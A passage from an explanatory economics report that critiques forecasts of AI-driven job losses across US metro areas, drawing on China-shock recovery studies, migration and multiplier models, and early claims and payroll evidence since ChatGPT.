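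| 1% | 17% | 36% | 60% | 80% |
| 10% | 69% | 86% | 94% | 98% |
| 25% | 87% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

Tasks that start at 25% end up almost fully automated with any of these steps, so the choice of step matters much more for tasks that start near 1%. The starting values for those tasks are uncertain because the logs contain few conversations about them relative to the amount of work. They also depend on the 25% assumption. If Digital Planet had assumed 10%, a task now at 1% would start at 0.4%, and the baseline step would take it to 37% instead of 60%.

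### From automated tasks to lost jobs

Digital Planet next reduces each task's weight in an occupation by the share that AI has taken over. It calculates how much work is left and whether that work requires more or less expertise than before. To convert these changes into employment, it uses a regression by Autor and Thompson (2025), who compared how tasks and employment changed across about 300 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. With the coefficients from the working-paper version, the formula is roughly:

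change in log employment = 1.3 × change in amount of tasks − 0.6 × change in expertise

The change in tasks is measured as a proportion and the change in expertise in standard deviations. If AI takes over 40% of an occupation's tasks and the expertise it requires stays the same, predicted employment falls by about 40%. If those are mostly the difficult tasks, so that required expertise falls by 0.3 standard deviations, more people can do the job and predicted employment falls by only 29%.

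This regression was a sensible source for a coefficient because it links changes in tasks to actual employment. But Digital Planet applies it to much larger changes than those in the data. In Autor and Thompson's plots, most occupations gain or lose less than 10% of their tasks per decade. According to The Fletcher School, the index projects that AI will automate 67% of historians' tasks within a few years. The older data don't show how employment responds to a change that large and fast.

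The regression also has the same limitation as a comparison of areas, because it shows only that occupations that lost tasks grew more slowly than others, not that they shrank. Digital Planet uses the two coefficients without the regression's constant, so it leaves out any growth common to all occupations. It also excludes new jobs that AI creates, because it considers the evidence on them too weak. The 9.3 million is therefore a sum of relative losses, and the net change in employment could be much smaller.

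The Fletcher School reports as a finding that each percentage point of automation eliminates 0.75 percentage points of jobs. This ratio mostly reflects the regression coefficients and Digital Planet's later adjustments, so it isn't separate evidence that automation destroys jobs.

The main adjustment is for physical work. Digital Planet sorts occupations into four groups by how physical they are, then cuts the predicted losses by nothing, a third, two-thirds or all. The published formula appears to contain an error. It subtracts 1 from a rating between 1 and 5 and then divides by 5, but it should divide by 4 to get the intended scale from 0 to 1. If Digital Planet used the formula as written, an occupation needs a rating above 4.75, instead of above 4, to have its predicted losses cut to zero, which would overstate losses in manual jobs.

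For the local figures, Digital Planet multiplies each occupation's predicted rate of job loss by local employment in that occupation and adds up the results, as in the shift-share formula. It predicts that 55% of computer programmers will lose their jobs, and it uses that rate in both San Jose and Toledo. The forecast leaves out any effect of the lost jobs on other local businesses.

### Which inputs are data?

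The table separates the index's measurements from its assumptions.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Jobs by occupation and area | Measured in a federal survey, May 2024 |
| Use of AI for each activity | Measured, but only for Claude and Copilot |
| How often workers do each task | Measured in O*NET's surveys |
| Expertise each task requires | Estimated from the wording of the task |
| Response of employment to task changes | Estimated from 1980–2018 data |
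| Most vulnerable tasks already 25% automated | Chosen |
| Same logistic curve for every task | Chosen |
| Step of 5 | Chosen |
| Reductions for physical work | Chosen |
| No new jobs | Chosen |

The ranking of places depends partly on measured inputs, since many people in San Jose work in occupations whose tasks people already hand over to chatbots. The national total depends much more on inputs that were chosen rather than measured. The range of 2.7 million to 19.5 million lost jobs comes from slower and faster adoption scenarios. It isn't a confidence interval, and it doesn't account for errors in the regression or for new jobs, which the estimate leaves out. The methodology gives the settings for the baseline but not for the two ends of the range.

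Digital Planet says the losses could occur over the next two to five years, but this horizon doesn't follow from the model. According to the methodology, the step doesn't correspond to a fixed length of time. The regression doesn't provide a timeline either, because the occupations in its data had almost four decades to adjust.

The horizon implies a speed of automation. If a step of 5 takes five years, the odds that AI does a given task must multiply by 2.7 each year, and a task with a 1% chance now would reach about 3% in a year. If the step takes two years, the odds must multiply by 12 each year, and the same task would reach 11%. Digital Planet could have estimated the speed from usage data for two dates. It warns that job losses may start slowly, because firms first have to upgrade systems and retrain staff.

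Digital Planet describes its results as scenarios, "not a forecast", but introduces its headline figures with "we project". The first description fits the method better.

### Can a coefficient from robots or trade be reused?

With no reliable β for generative AI, a forecaster might borrow one from an earlier shock. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) reports that Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), studying industrial robots in American commuting zones, found that one more robot per thousand workers reduces the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. If about six in ten people have jobs, the employment effect is roughly three jobs lost per robot.

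The first obstacle is that nobody can count AI the way they count robots, which is why Huang counted firms instead of machines. To use the robot coefficient, a forecaster would have to decide how many chatbot subscriptions or coding agents equal one robot. If she chose ten instead of 100, her forecast would be ten times as large.

Measuring both shocks in hours of work would solve the problem of units, but the trade coefficient still might not apply to AI. Chinese competition took sales from American factories without lowering their costs. AI lowers an accounting firm's costs, so the firm can cut its prices and attract more clients. AI can therefore take over part of the accountants' work while raising demand for the rest.

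The outcome depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Suppose AI reduces the labour needed for each tax return by 20%, labour is the firm's only cost, AI is almost free and the firm passes on the whole saving. If ε is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price, employment changes to:

new employment / old employment = 0.8^(1 − ε)

| Response of demand (ε) | Change in number of returns | Change in accountants employed |
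|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −20% |
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | +25% | None |
| 1.5 | +40% | +12% |

Exposure is the same in every row, so an exposure score can't show which row applies. The elasticity probably varies between occupations too. Most people need only one tax return a year, however cheap it becomes, but a company might order much more software if programming became cheaper. A single β for all office work would then be wrong for both accountants and programmers. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) also makes the general point that lower costs can raise demand enough for employment in an industry to grow. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

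Robots are a closer match to AI than imports are, because robots and AI both reduce the costs of the firms that use them. The robot coefficient already includes any extra demand those lower costs created. But it reflects demand for cars and other factory goods, and demand for legal advice or software may respond quite differently to lower costs. Some imports also cut costs. Cheap foreign steel hurts American steelmakers but helps carmakers, so even in trade, a coefficient estimated from imports that compete with domestic products would be a poor guide to the effect of cheaper inputs.

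Current evidence doesn't even settle whether AI exposure raises or lowers employment. Researchers writing in ProMarket, an online publication based at the University of Chicago, compared industries within each state and found that by 2024, employment had risen by 3.9% and output by about 10% for each standard deviation of AI exposure. The commuting-zone studies found a negative effect on employment.

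The researchers attribute these gains to workplace tools such as GitHub Copilot, but the gains began in 2021 and Copilot did not become publicly available until June 2022. The pandemic boom in office work is at least as likely an explanation. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* reviews the best-known exposure studies and finds positive, negative and neutral effects on employment. Whether a forecast shows AI creating or destroying jobs therefore depends on which study's coefficient the forecaster uses.

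A borrowed coefficient could also misestimate how much of the damage falls on jobs and how much on pay. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, mapped 306 occupations by the cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills they require, and assumed that workers move less easily between occupations with very different skills. Both AI and older automation affect clusters of occupations with similar skills. If AI reduces demand for bookkeepers, the jobs they could most easily move into, such as payroll clerk, are likely to be exposed too.

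Fan's model implies that fewer workers then change occupations and that wages fall further. Some people would keep their jobs at lower pay, and a forecast that counts only lost jobs would miss that harm. A forecaster who has to publish a number now would do better to give results for several values of ε and of the common effect, and to report changes in both pay and jobs.

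## How losses spread and how places recover

A metro area that replaces 10,000 lost jobs within two years suffers far less than one that is still short of them 20 years later, but both can have the same exposure score. The best evidence on recovery comes from places that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports, because economists have followed those places and the people who worked there for almost two decades.

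### The long aftermath of the China shock

*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) extends the authors' original study to 2019. Chinese competition had stopped intensifying by about 2010, so the later data show how local economies fared after the shock levelled off. On average, exposed zones still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019. The estimates imply that import competition reduced the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points, and that 86% of this loss translated into lower overall employment.

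Between 2000 and 2019, income per person grew by about 1.8 percentage points less in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Government benefits replaced little of the lost income. Most of the extra benefits were Social Security and Medicare, which mainly go to people who have retired or can't work for medical reasons.

Other local shocks also had lasting effects. Coal-mining areas still had depressed employment rates more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980, and the places the Great Recession hit hardest still had them ten years after it ended.

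### New jobs for new workers

A place can regain jobs without the people who lost them finding new ones. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) tracks places and workers separately, using linked Census Bureau records that show where individuals worked from 2000 to 2019. The table shows how one standard deviation more import exposure affected a zone relative to other zones. The jobs figures are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000, and the employment rate is in percentage points.

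| Measure | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate | −1.4 | −1.0 |

Total employment recovered, but the employment rate did not, because the population grew. Suppose a zone has 1,000 working-age people and 700 of them have jobs. If it gains 21 jobs and 45 working-age people, the share with a job falls from 70% to 69%.

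More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and most of the rest were in shops and restaurants. They went largely to people who had been under 18 in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first recorded American job. Former factory workers accounted for only about 6% of the growth outside manufacturing.

The factory workers themselves partly recovered. Their employment rate fell by almost one percentage point per standard deviation of exposure by 2010, and most of that gap had closed by 2019. But workers who started on low or middling pay were less likely than similar workers elsewhere to move up into well-paid jobs, and some middling earners fell into the bottom third. Those who started in the top third had almost caught up by 2019.

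The 2021 study found small population losses among immigrants and among US-born people aged 25 to 39, while the 2025 study found population growth. Both found that employment rates were still depressed in 2019, so that result is safer to use in a forecast.

More than half of the decline in factory jobs came from fewer young people starting them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern among young workers in AI-exposed occupations. If AI follows this pattern, an occupation could shrink for years with few layoffs, and the main question for a local economy would be what its school-leavers and graduates do instead.

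### Which places replaced their lost jobs

Hickory and Raleigh, two commuting zones in North Carolina, were both in the top 5% of zones for import exposure between 2000 and 2012, but they began the period with different levels of manufacturing employment and education. In 2000, 43% of Hickory's working-age residents had manufacturing jobs and 16% had a bachelor's degree, compared with 17% and 34% in Raleigh.

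In their 2021 study, Autor and colleagues split all zones by education and found that the lasting damage was concentrated in less educated zones like Hickory. In those zones, one extra percentage point of import penetration lowered the overall employment rate by 2.5 points by 2019. In more educated zones, the rate had recovered and may even have risen. Zones that depended on a few industries also seemed to do worse, but the evidence is weaker.

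*The China Shock Revisited* (Bloom, Handley and colleagues, 2024) found a similar divide in Census records of individual workplaces from 1997 to 2007. It compared 143 well-educated zones, mainly on the coasts and around large cities, with 325 less educated manufacturing zones, mostly in the Midwest and South. The table shows the effect of each group's average import exposure, as a percentage of all local jobs per year.

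| Jobs | Well-educated zones | Less educated manufacturing zones |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Services | +0.74 | +0.29 |
| Total | +0.53 | +0.08 |

Educated and less educated zones lost factory jobs at the same rate, but the educated zones gained far more service jobs. By one estimate, the China shock explains about half of the difference in job growth between the two groups. Much of the change happened inside existing companies. About 40% of the manufacturing job loss came from plants that stayed open but switched their main activity to work such as research, management or wholesaling. Nearly all of this switching happened in educated zones.

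The original China study found no such gain in services. Bloom and colleagues attribute the difference to how researchers classify industries, measure import competition and choose which years to compare. They consider their own choices more natural but do not call the others wrong. Even with their measure of exposure, the share of residents with jobs fell in exposed zones. Bloom and colleagues suspect that commuters from other zones filled many of the new positions in the big coastal cities. The service gains are therefore better evidence that jobs stayed in educated places than that the people living there remained employed.

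Language models can now also do research and management work. Raleigh could replace factory jobs with office jobs in 2005, but it is less clear what would replace office jobs.

### Two forecasts for office cities

EIG expects AI to do less local damage than Chinese imports did. Most workers exposed to Chinese competition had no education beyond high school, and only 6% had an advanced degree. In EIG's broadest group of AI-exposed workers, most have a bachelor's degree and 18% have an advanced one. They also earn more, and higher-paid workers lost less in the trade shock. Over 16 years, low-paid manufacturing workers in exposed industries lost the equivalent of 1.2 years of their initial earnings compared with similar workers in other industries, while the best-paid third lost essentially nothing.

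EIG's other main argument is that places can absorb a dispersed shock more easily. Layoffs and closures eliminate about 30 million American jobs in a normal year, and most of the workers who lose them find other work. A few million more losses, spread evenly, would add little to that turnover. The Federal Reserve can also cut interest rates in response to a nationwide shock, which it can't do for one struggling town.

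EIG says it could be wrong if AI displaces workers much faster than imports did, or displaces far more of them. It thinks both are unlikely, partly because data centres take years to build. AI agents are improving rapidly on freelance projects, which makes faster displacement harder to dismiss, although firms may adopt agents much more slowly than the agents improve. Lower interest rates would help less than in an ordinary recession. They can raise spending, but an employer with more orders may buy more AI instead of rehiring its clerks.

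Angelo (2026), in *The China shock hollowed out factory towns*, reports Bhaskar Chakravorti's argument that a "Wired Belt" of coastal cities and university regions could lose office jobs and decline as the Rust Belt's factory towns did. Chakravorti also expects displaced office workers to have more political force than factory workers had, because they write well, analyse data and know how to reach their representatives. If he is right, they might get help sooner.

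His case rests mainly on Digital Planet's estimates of how many jobs AI will take, which are of little use for predicting how cities would recover. Even those estimates put only about one job in ten at risk in San Jose, the worst-hit metro. Manufacturing made up a far larger share of Hickory's jobs. San Jose would decline like a factory town only if the initial losses spread to other businesses or displaced workers couldn't find similar work anywhere.

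### Whether there will be anywhere better to go

More educated zones recovered from the trade shock partly because people left. One extra point of import penetration reduced the working-age population there by about 9% by 2019, while in less educated zones it had no measurable effect. Leaving depended on finding work elsewhere, and employers in many other cities were hiring graduates.

Borusyak, Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2023), in *Understanding Migration Responses to Local Shocks*, show why this matters. In their model, people compare conditions at home with conditions in the places they might move to. In simplified form:

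population change_i ≈ θ × (d_i − Σ_j m_ij d_j)

Here d_i is the change in demand for workers in area i, and θ measures how readily people move. The weight m_ij is larger for places that exchange many migrants with area i, so the sum is the average change in the places its residents would probably move to. If demand falls by 5% both at home and in all of those places, nobody gains by moving, however mobile they are.

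If one exposed worker in ten loses a job, as the earlier rough estimate assumes, the incentive to leave could be much weaker for AI than it was for Chinese imports. Job losses from Chinese imports were 2.4 percentage points larger in the ten most exposed zones than in an average zone, but with AI the gap would be only 0.5 points. Moving would probably help AI-exposed workers even less than that, because someone who leaves San Jose is more likely to choose Seattle or Austin, which are also more exposed than average, than an average zone.

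People who find it hard to change industries have even less reason to move, because they face their industry's problems wherever they live. The same reasoning applies to occupations. A paralegal who moves from San Francisco to Denver without changing occupation can still be displaced, because Denver's law firms can buy the same software.

EIG's case is weaker because its two main arguments are in tension. If AI losses are spread more evenly, each place can absorb them more easily, but displaced workers gain less by moving. The evidence that well-paid workers lost little comes from a period when demand for them was rising. San Jose, an extreme example, was heavily exposed to Chinese competition because it made computers, but well-paid jobs outside manufacturing grew so fast there that Autor and colleagues left it out of the 2025 study as an outlier.

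The Great Recession is a better test in one respect, because it hit the whole country at once. EIG notes that the workers with the highest initial earnings were the least likely to be jobless in 2015. But educated workers were also less likely to lose their jobs in the first place, and the recession did not make office work less useful to employers. It shows that such workers cope well with a general slump, but not that they would cope well with a lasting fall in demand for their skills.

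Other research suggests that Americans do move when local demand for workers changes. Foschi et al. (2025) found that when demand for workers rises in a region, population growth accounts for about 60% of the increase in employment after five years. People aged 20 to 35 respond most, and the response has not weakened since the 1950s. Wasser and Wozniak (2026) compared several kinds of local shock and found little migration after trade shocks but a meaningful amount after more general changes in demand. The low migration of factory workers may therefore be a poor guide to whether office workers will move.

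Robots are probably the closest precedent for AI. *Local Shocks and Internal Migration* compares them with Chinese imports and finds that both sharply reduced manufacturing employment, but only robots substantially reduced the local population. This is probably because robots also eliminated jobs outside manufacturing and imports did not. If job losses from AI also spread beyond the industries directly affected, people may leave the most exposed cities even though conditions elsewhere are only slightly better.

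EIG's forecast is most convincing if AI displaces one occupation at a time, because a displaced analyst could then become a project manager or move to a city that still needs analysts. If AI reduces demand for analysts, project managers and accountants everywhere within a few years, a degree will protect workers much less than it protected them from Chinese imports.

### How office layoffs reach restaurants and shops

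When a software company in Seattle sells to customers across the country, its staff spend part of their pay at local restaurants, dentists and hairdressers. The local multiplier is the number of local service jobs that each job in the tradable sector supports, where the tradable sector means businesses that sell goods or services outside the area.

van Dijk (2017), in *Local employment multipliers in U.S. cities*, estimated that each additional tradable job creates 1.6 to 1.7 jobs in local services. For high-wage workers, the figure was 2.0 to 2.3, and for low-wage workers there was no significant effect. If the same multiplier works in reverse, the total loss is:

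total jobs lost = tradable jobs lost × (1 + multiplier)

A metro that lost 10,000 well-paid jobs in software and finance would lose 30,000 to 33,000 jobs in total. On these figures, such layoffs in Seattle would hurt its cafés more than the loss of the same number of low-paid call centre jobs would hurt cafés in another town.

The size of the multiplier is uncertain. In an earlier working paper, also called *Local Employment Multipliers in U.S. cities*, van Dijk put the average at 1.02 and argued that a well-known estimate by the economist Enrico Moretti was 0.57 too high. With a multiplier of 1.02, a metro that lost 10,000 tradable jobs would lose about 20,000 jobs in total.

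The trade shock suggests that losses may spread less than this. In the less educated zones of the 2021 study, one extra point of import penetration reduced manufacturing employment by 1.74 points and total employment by 2.47, or about 0.4 other jobs lost for each factory job. Many people who lost work stayed in town, and savings and benefits let them keep spending. Highly paid office workers have more savings, which would limit the initial drop in spending, but they also spend more on local services and may be more likely to leave.

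Multipliers for tradable jobs don't apply to exposed office workers whose employers mostly serve local people, such as hospital billing clerks. A coefficient for total local employment already includes jobs lost in restaurants and shops, so a forecaster who adds a multiplier to it would count those losses twice. A forecast that adds up losses by occupation, as Digital Planet's does, leaves them out.

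In *The Geography of Remote Work*, Althoff, Eckert and colleagues (2021) used the pandemic's sudden shift to working from home to test how much local services depend on spending by well-paid business-service workers. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Remote Work by High-Skill Workers Hurt Local Service Economies*, urban neighbourhoods where more of these workers lived lost more residents. Visits to local businesses such as restaurants and shops also fell more there, as did residents' spending on services. Low-skill service workers in big cities lost more hours of work than those in rural areas.

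Remote work may not explain the whole gap, because dense neighbourhoods differed in other ways during the pandemic, such as how much people feared infection. Most remote workers also kept their salaries and could spend them near their new homes. AI layoffs would eliminate those salaries, though probably over years instead of weeks. The pandemic is therefore better evidence about who is vulnerable than about how many jobs a city would lose.

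The spread of losses to other workers also weakens EIG's comparison, which counts only the workers whose own tasks AI can do. If programmers in Seattle lose their jobs, some of the harm will fall on waiters and cleaners. Low-paid workers like these recovered worst from the trade shock, and moving is unlikely to help them much if office workers in other cities are also spending less.

### Exposed workers with little to fall back on

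Some workers whose own jobs are highly exposed would struggle as well. Manning and Aguirre built an index of adaptive capacity, meaning how well people in an occupation could cope with losing their jobs. It combines their savings, their age, the population density of the places where they work, and how easily their skills transfer to other occupations, with more weight on occupations that are growing. Earlier research links each of these factors to recovery. After the Great Recession, for example, displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work than those aged 35 to 44.

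Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, such as software developers, lawyers and financial managers. The 6.1 million vulnerable workers mentioned earlier, 4.2% of all workers studied, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt. Besides office clerks and secretaries, they include 965,000 receptionists and information clerks and 831,000 medical secretaries.

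Their share of employment ranges from 2.4% to 6.9% across metropolitan areas. Besides the college towns and state capitals already named from the Brookings map, places with high shares include Springfield, Illinois; Frankfort, Kentucky; Huntsville, Texas; and small towns in New Mexico and Oklahoma. Chakravorti also expects heavy losses among knowledge workers around universities, but secretaries there may be the least able to recover.

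A large metro can have far more of these workers than a small town with a higher share. At 6.9%, a town with 30,000 jobs would have about 2,100 of them, while a metro with five million jobs would have 120,000 even at the lowest share. Programmes that target only the places with the highest shares would therefore miss most of the people. However, a displaced clerk in a large metro has many more employers to try.

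The index describes occupations, so it can't distinguish a 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco from a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small firm. It also relies mostly on evidence from local job losses that happened while related occupations were stable, so Brookings warns that it may be less informative if AI affects many related occupations at once.

The measure of skills has the same weakness because it uses official projections of which occupations will grow between 2024 and 2034. A developer scores well partly because the projections show growth in jobs she could move into. If AI reduces demand for those jobs too, many of the 26.5 million people in supposedly resilient occupations will find it harder to recover than the index suggests. The 6.1 million figure is less sensitive to this problem, since many clerks would have little in savings even if the projections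 were right.

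## Checking forecasts against outcomes

Forecasters disagree about how many jobs AI will displace, which cities will lose them and how well those cities will recover. Later employment figures can settle some of these disagreements, but only if the forecasts are specific enough for the figures to contradict them. Digital Planet's range of 2.7 million to 19.5 million jobs lost over two to five years is consistent with very different outcomes.

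### What a fair test needs

Before anyone knows the outcome, a forecaster should publish a ranking of areas and an expected employment change for each, with a range. She should also commit to every choice that could change the ranking. These include the exposure score, the AI model that rated the tasks, the year of the job shares, the version of the commuting zones, and whether the outcome counts jobs where people work or where they live. Otherwise she could try several scores afterwards and report the one that fits best. The forecast also needs an end date and a named source for the employment figures.

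The expected changes should be relative to the national average, because shift-share forecasts are of little use for predicting the change that all areas share. In a recession, a forecast of losses everywhere would look accurate even if its ranking of areas were useless.

The forecaster then needs a baseline, a simple rule that ignores AI. Past job growth is an obvious choice. An area's share of office jobs is a stricter test, because if it predicts job losses as well as the detailed exposure scores do, the scores haven't improved the forecast.

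In the invented example below, changes are measured over three years, in percentage points relative to the national average. The baseline assumes each metro repeats its growth from the previous three years.

| Metro | Forecast | Stated range | Baseline | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −4.0 | −5.0 to −3.0 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| Q | −2.0 | −3.0 to −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| R | 0.0 | −1.0 to +1.0 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
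| S | +2.0 | +1.0 to +3.0 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| T | +4.0 | +3.0 to +5.0 | −0.6 | +1.0 |

The rank correlation measures how well the predicted order matches the actual one:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a metro's predicted and actual rank, and n is the number of metros. The forecast's only ranking error is swapping P and Q, so its rank correlation is 0.9, compared with −0.1 for the baseline. But its predictions differ from the actual change by 1.9 points on average, compared with 0.8 for the baseline, and its ranges contain the actual change in only one metro out of five. The forecast is therefore better for deciding which metros should get help first, while the baseline is better for estimating lost tax revenue.

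Coverage is easy to achieve with a wide enough range, so the forecaster should also report how wide her ranges are.

A test on 600 commuting zones provides less evidence than 600 independent tests would, because zones with similar job mixes gain and lose jobs together, as Adão and colleagues' placebo experiment showed. One slump in the technology industry could make a map appear accurate in San Jose, Seattle and Austin at once. Several rounds of forecasts would be more convincing than one. Even then, a good record would show that the map predicts job losses without showing that AI causes them.

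### What a forecaster could have known in 1999

The China shock is over, so economists can test what trade shock methods would have forecast, using only information that was public at the time, against what happened. *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (Pierce and Schott, 2016) uses a measure suited to this test.

From 1980, the United States charged Chinese goods the same low tariffs as goods from most other trading partners, but it had to renew this arrangement every year. Without renewal, tariffs would have jumped to rates dating from 1930. In 1999 those rates averaged 37%, compared with 4% for the low ones. The gap averaged 33 percentage points across industries, with a standard deviation of 14 points. The House voted every year from 1990 to 2001 on whether to end the low rates. It voted to end them each year from 1990 to 1992, but the Senate did not agree.

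The risk discouraged companies from moving production to China. A representative of the toymaker Mattel told Congress that losing the low rates would be catastrophic, because toys would face a 70% tariff. Congress made the low rates permanent in October 2000, and the change took effect when China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) at the end of 2001.

After 2001, industries with larger tariff gaps lost more jobs. An industry at the 75th percentile, with a gap of 40 percentage points, lost about 8% more of its employment than one at the 25th percentile, with a gap of 23 points. The gap had no statistically significant relationship with employment before 2001, and the relationship grew stronger afterwards. In the European Union, which had given China the equivalent of permanent low tariffs in 1980, factory jobs were unrelated to the American tariff gap.

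Every figure needed to calculate the gaps was available in 1999, so a forecaster could have multiplied each industry's gap by its share of local jobs and ranked every county in the country. The gaps can't simply reflect which industries were already declining in the 1990s, because rates set about 70 years before then account for 79% of the variation in the gaps between industries.

A forecaster in 1999 could not have predicted the size of the losses as easily, because the 8% estimate comes from what happened after 2001. Suppose one county has 20% of its jobs in industries with a 40-point gap, and another has 20% in industries with a 23-point gap. Using that estimate, the first county would lose about 1.6% more of its jobs than the second.

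She would also have had to recognise that a policy could matter without changing any tariff that importers actually paid. The US International Trade Commission's official forecast, *Assessment of the Economic Effects on the United States of China's Accession* (September 1999), noted that the United States would not have to change its own trade policies when China joined the WTO, except for quotas on textiles and clothing. Its model of the world economy therefore simulated cuts in China's tariffs and the end of those quotas. That was a reasonable reading of the agreement, but it left out the threat of higher American tariffs, which was about to end.

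There were clues that this threat mattered. Pierce and Schott cite a 1994 government report in which American firms called the annual renewal the most important issue in trade with China. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, warned during the debate that the deal would severely reduce manufacturing employment.

Predicting these job losses would have been harder than it looks in hindsight. By 2016, Pierce and Schott knew which policy had changed and when factory jobs had disappeared. A forecaster in 1999 could just as reasonably have ranked industries by how much labour they used, how much textile quotas protected them, or how much they had gained from the technology boom. A fair test on past data would score all of these rankings, including those that predicted job losses poorly. AI forecasters must also choose among measures, but they have no published schedule of tariff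 rates and no single date on which policy changes.

### How the offshoring forecast did

In 2007, the economist Alan Blinder scored American occupations from 0 to 100 on how easily they could move abroad. His well-known measure was largely a forecast about office work. The scores depended on whether the work had to happen in a particular place and whether its quality would suffer at a distance. Programmers and data-entry workers scored high, and janitors and childcare workers scored low.

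*Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek, 2019) compared Blinder's offshorability scores with a decade of job growth in 414 occupations and found no relationship. According to a news report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), 15 of the 26 occupations that Blinder called highly offshorable added jobs and 11 cut them. The 26 together lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years. Data-entry work shrank, but the number of actuaries kept growing.

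The scores did predict which occupations would shift most toward working at home. The share of American workers who work at home rose from 3.3% in 2000 to 5.2% in 2017, and over the last decade of that period it rose most in the occupations with the highest offshoring scores. Blinder had correctly identified work that people could do from anywhere, but employers mostly let Americans do it from home instead of sending it abroad. Ozimek wrote the report for Upwork, an online marketplace for remote freelancers, which has an interest in this conclusion, but the figures on jobs and working at home come from the Census Bureau.

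The list failed as a forecast of job growth. Whether offshoring displaced anyone is less clear, because fast-growing demand for programmers and actuaries may have hidden any losses. None of the regression variants Ozimek describes controls for other causes of job growth. *Alternative measures of offshorability* provides some separate evidence. It classified jobs using a household survey and professional coders, and about 25% were offshorable on every measure. Offshorability had no systematic effect on wages or the chance of a layoff.

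A local map based on Blinder's scores would probably have highlighted many of the same office cities as today's AI maps. But it would have predicted poorly which of those cities would lose jobs, because the scores were unrelated to job growth across occupations.

### Whether exposed places use more AI

Forecasters can start checking a forecast before any jobs disappear by testing whether AI adoption follows exposure. They can predict each metro's AI use from its job mix and the national average for each occupation, then compare the prediction with a local survey. If people in Seattle use much more AI than predicted, adoption depends on the place as well as the job, and a forecast based only on job mix will probably understate Seattle's losses.

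A survey would have to be large to detect differences in AI use between metros. Suppose office workers spend 10% of their hours using AI and other workers spend 2%. A metro where 60% of workers have office jobs should average 6.8%, and one where 40% do should average 5.2%, a difference of 1.6 points. If individual use has a standard deviation of 15 points, a survey of 500 people in each metro would estimate that difference with a standard error of about 0.95 points, so the survey could easily fail to detect it.

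The survey should also be independent of the exposure score. A score built from Claude logs will agree with local Claude use partly because both measure Claude use.

An occupation's exposure to AI is only moderately correlated with its use of AI. California Policy Lab compared Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings with each occupation's share of Claude use in December 2024 and January 2025, and found a correlation of 0.55. Computer programmers scored 95% on the ratings and accounted for about 6% of use, while proofreaders scored 97.5% and accounted for 0.04%. Some of that difference reflects the size of the occupations and Claude's popularity with software developers. Still, a town with many proofreaders and a town with many programmers could have similar exposure scores and adopt AI at very different rates.

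Data on working hours show a similar pattern. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) compared exposure with the share of hours that workers spend using AI in 22 broad occupation groups. The estimated slope is positive, at 0.23, but uncertain. One method gives an interval of −0.09 to 0.56, which includes zero, and another gives 0.04 to 0.42. Their exposure measure also comes partly from Claude logs, but the hours come from a separate survey of workers.

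Firms that adopt AI may not cut jobs. Liberty Street Economics reports that in the New York Fed's district, significantly more firms say they are retraining workers in exposed occupations than say they are hiring fewer of them. These are self-reports, and firms' answers could change as AI agents improve.

### Jobs, hiring and claims since ChatGPT

Four sources track what has happened to exposed workers since late 2022. Only one publishes results for separate local areas.

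| Source | Data | Main comparison | Result | Results by place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Policy Lab | New unemployment claims in California, to May 2026 | Occupations with high and low exposure | No statewide surge, but a rise in the Bay Area | 14 regions |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payrolls covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, to June 2026 | Exposed and less exposed occupations, by age | Young workers in exposed jobs 19% behind, no comparable gap for experienced workers | None in the main findings |
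| *You’re (not) Hired* | Government employment records by industry and state | Workers aged 22 to 24 in more and less exposed industries | Employment down 12% in the most exposed fifth over ten quarters | States pooled in the main findings |
| Liberty Street Economics | Online job postings, 2018 to 2025 | Occupations scoring above and below 0.2 | Gap opened before ChatGPT and stabilised after 2023 | None |

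California is the closest thing to a local test. California Policy Lab calls an occupation highly exposed if its exposure score is in the top quarter. Claims from these occupations rose by more than 50% in the Bay Area after ChatGPT came out, and in May 2026 they were still high compared with the rest of the state. Before the release, claims from highly exposed workers had followed similar trends in the Bay Area and elsewhere in California. Exposure maps rank San Jose and San Francisco near the top, so the rise occurred where a forecaster using those maps would expect it.

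The Bay Area is also where a forecaster would expect layoffs if technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The lab thinks overhiring explains much of the initial rise in claims in 2023 but less easily explains why they stayed high into 2026. The average exposure of Bay Area claimants had also started to rise several months before ChatGPT's release.

The figures count claims, not the share of exposed workers who file them. If Bay Area companies employed many more programmers in 2023 than in 2019, claims could have risen without any change in each programmer's risk of a layoff. The comparisons also have no standard errors, because California Policy Lab has only one figure per group per month.

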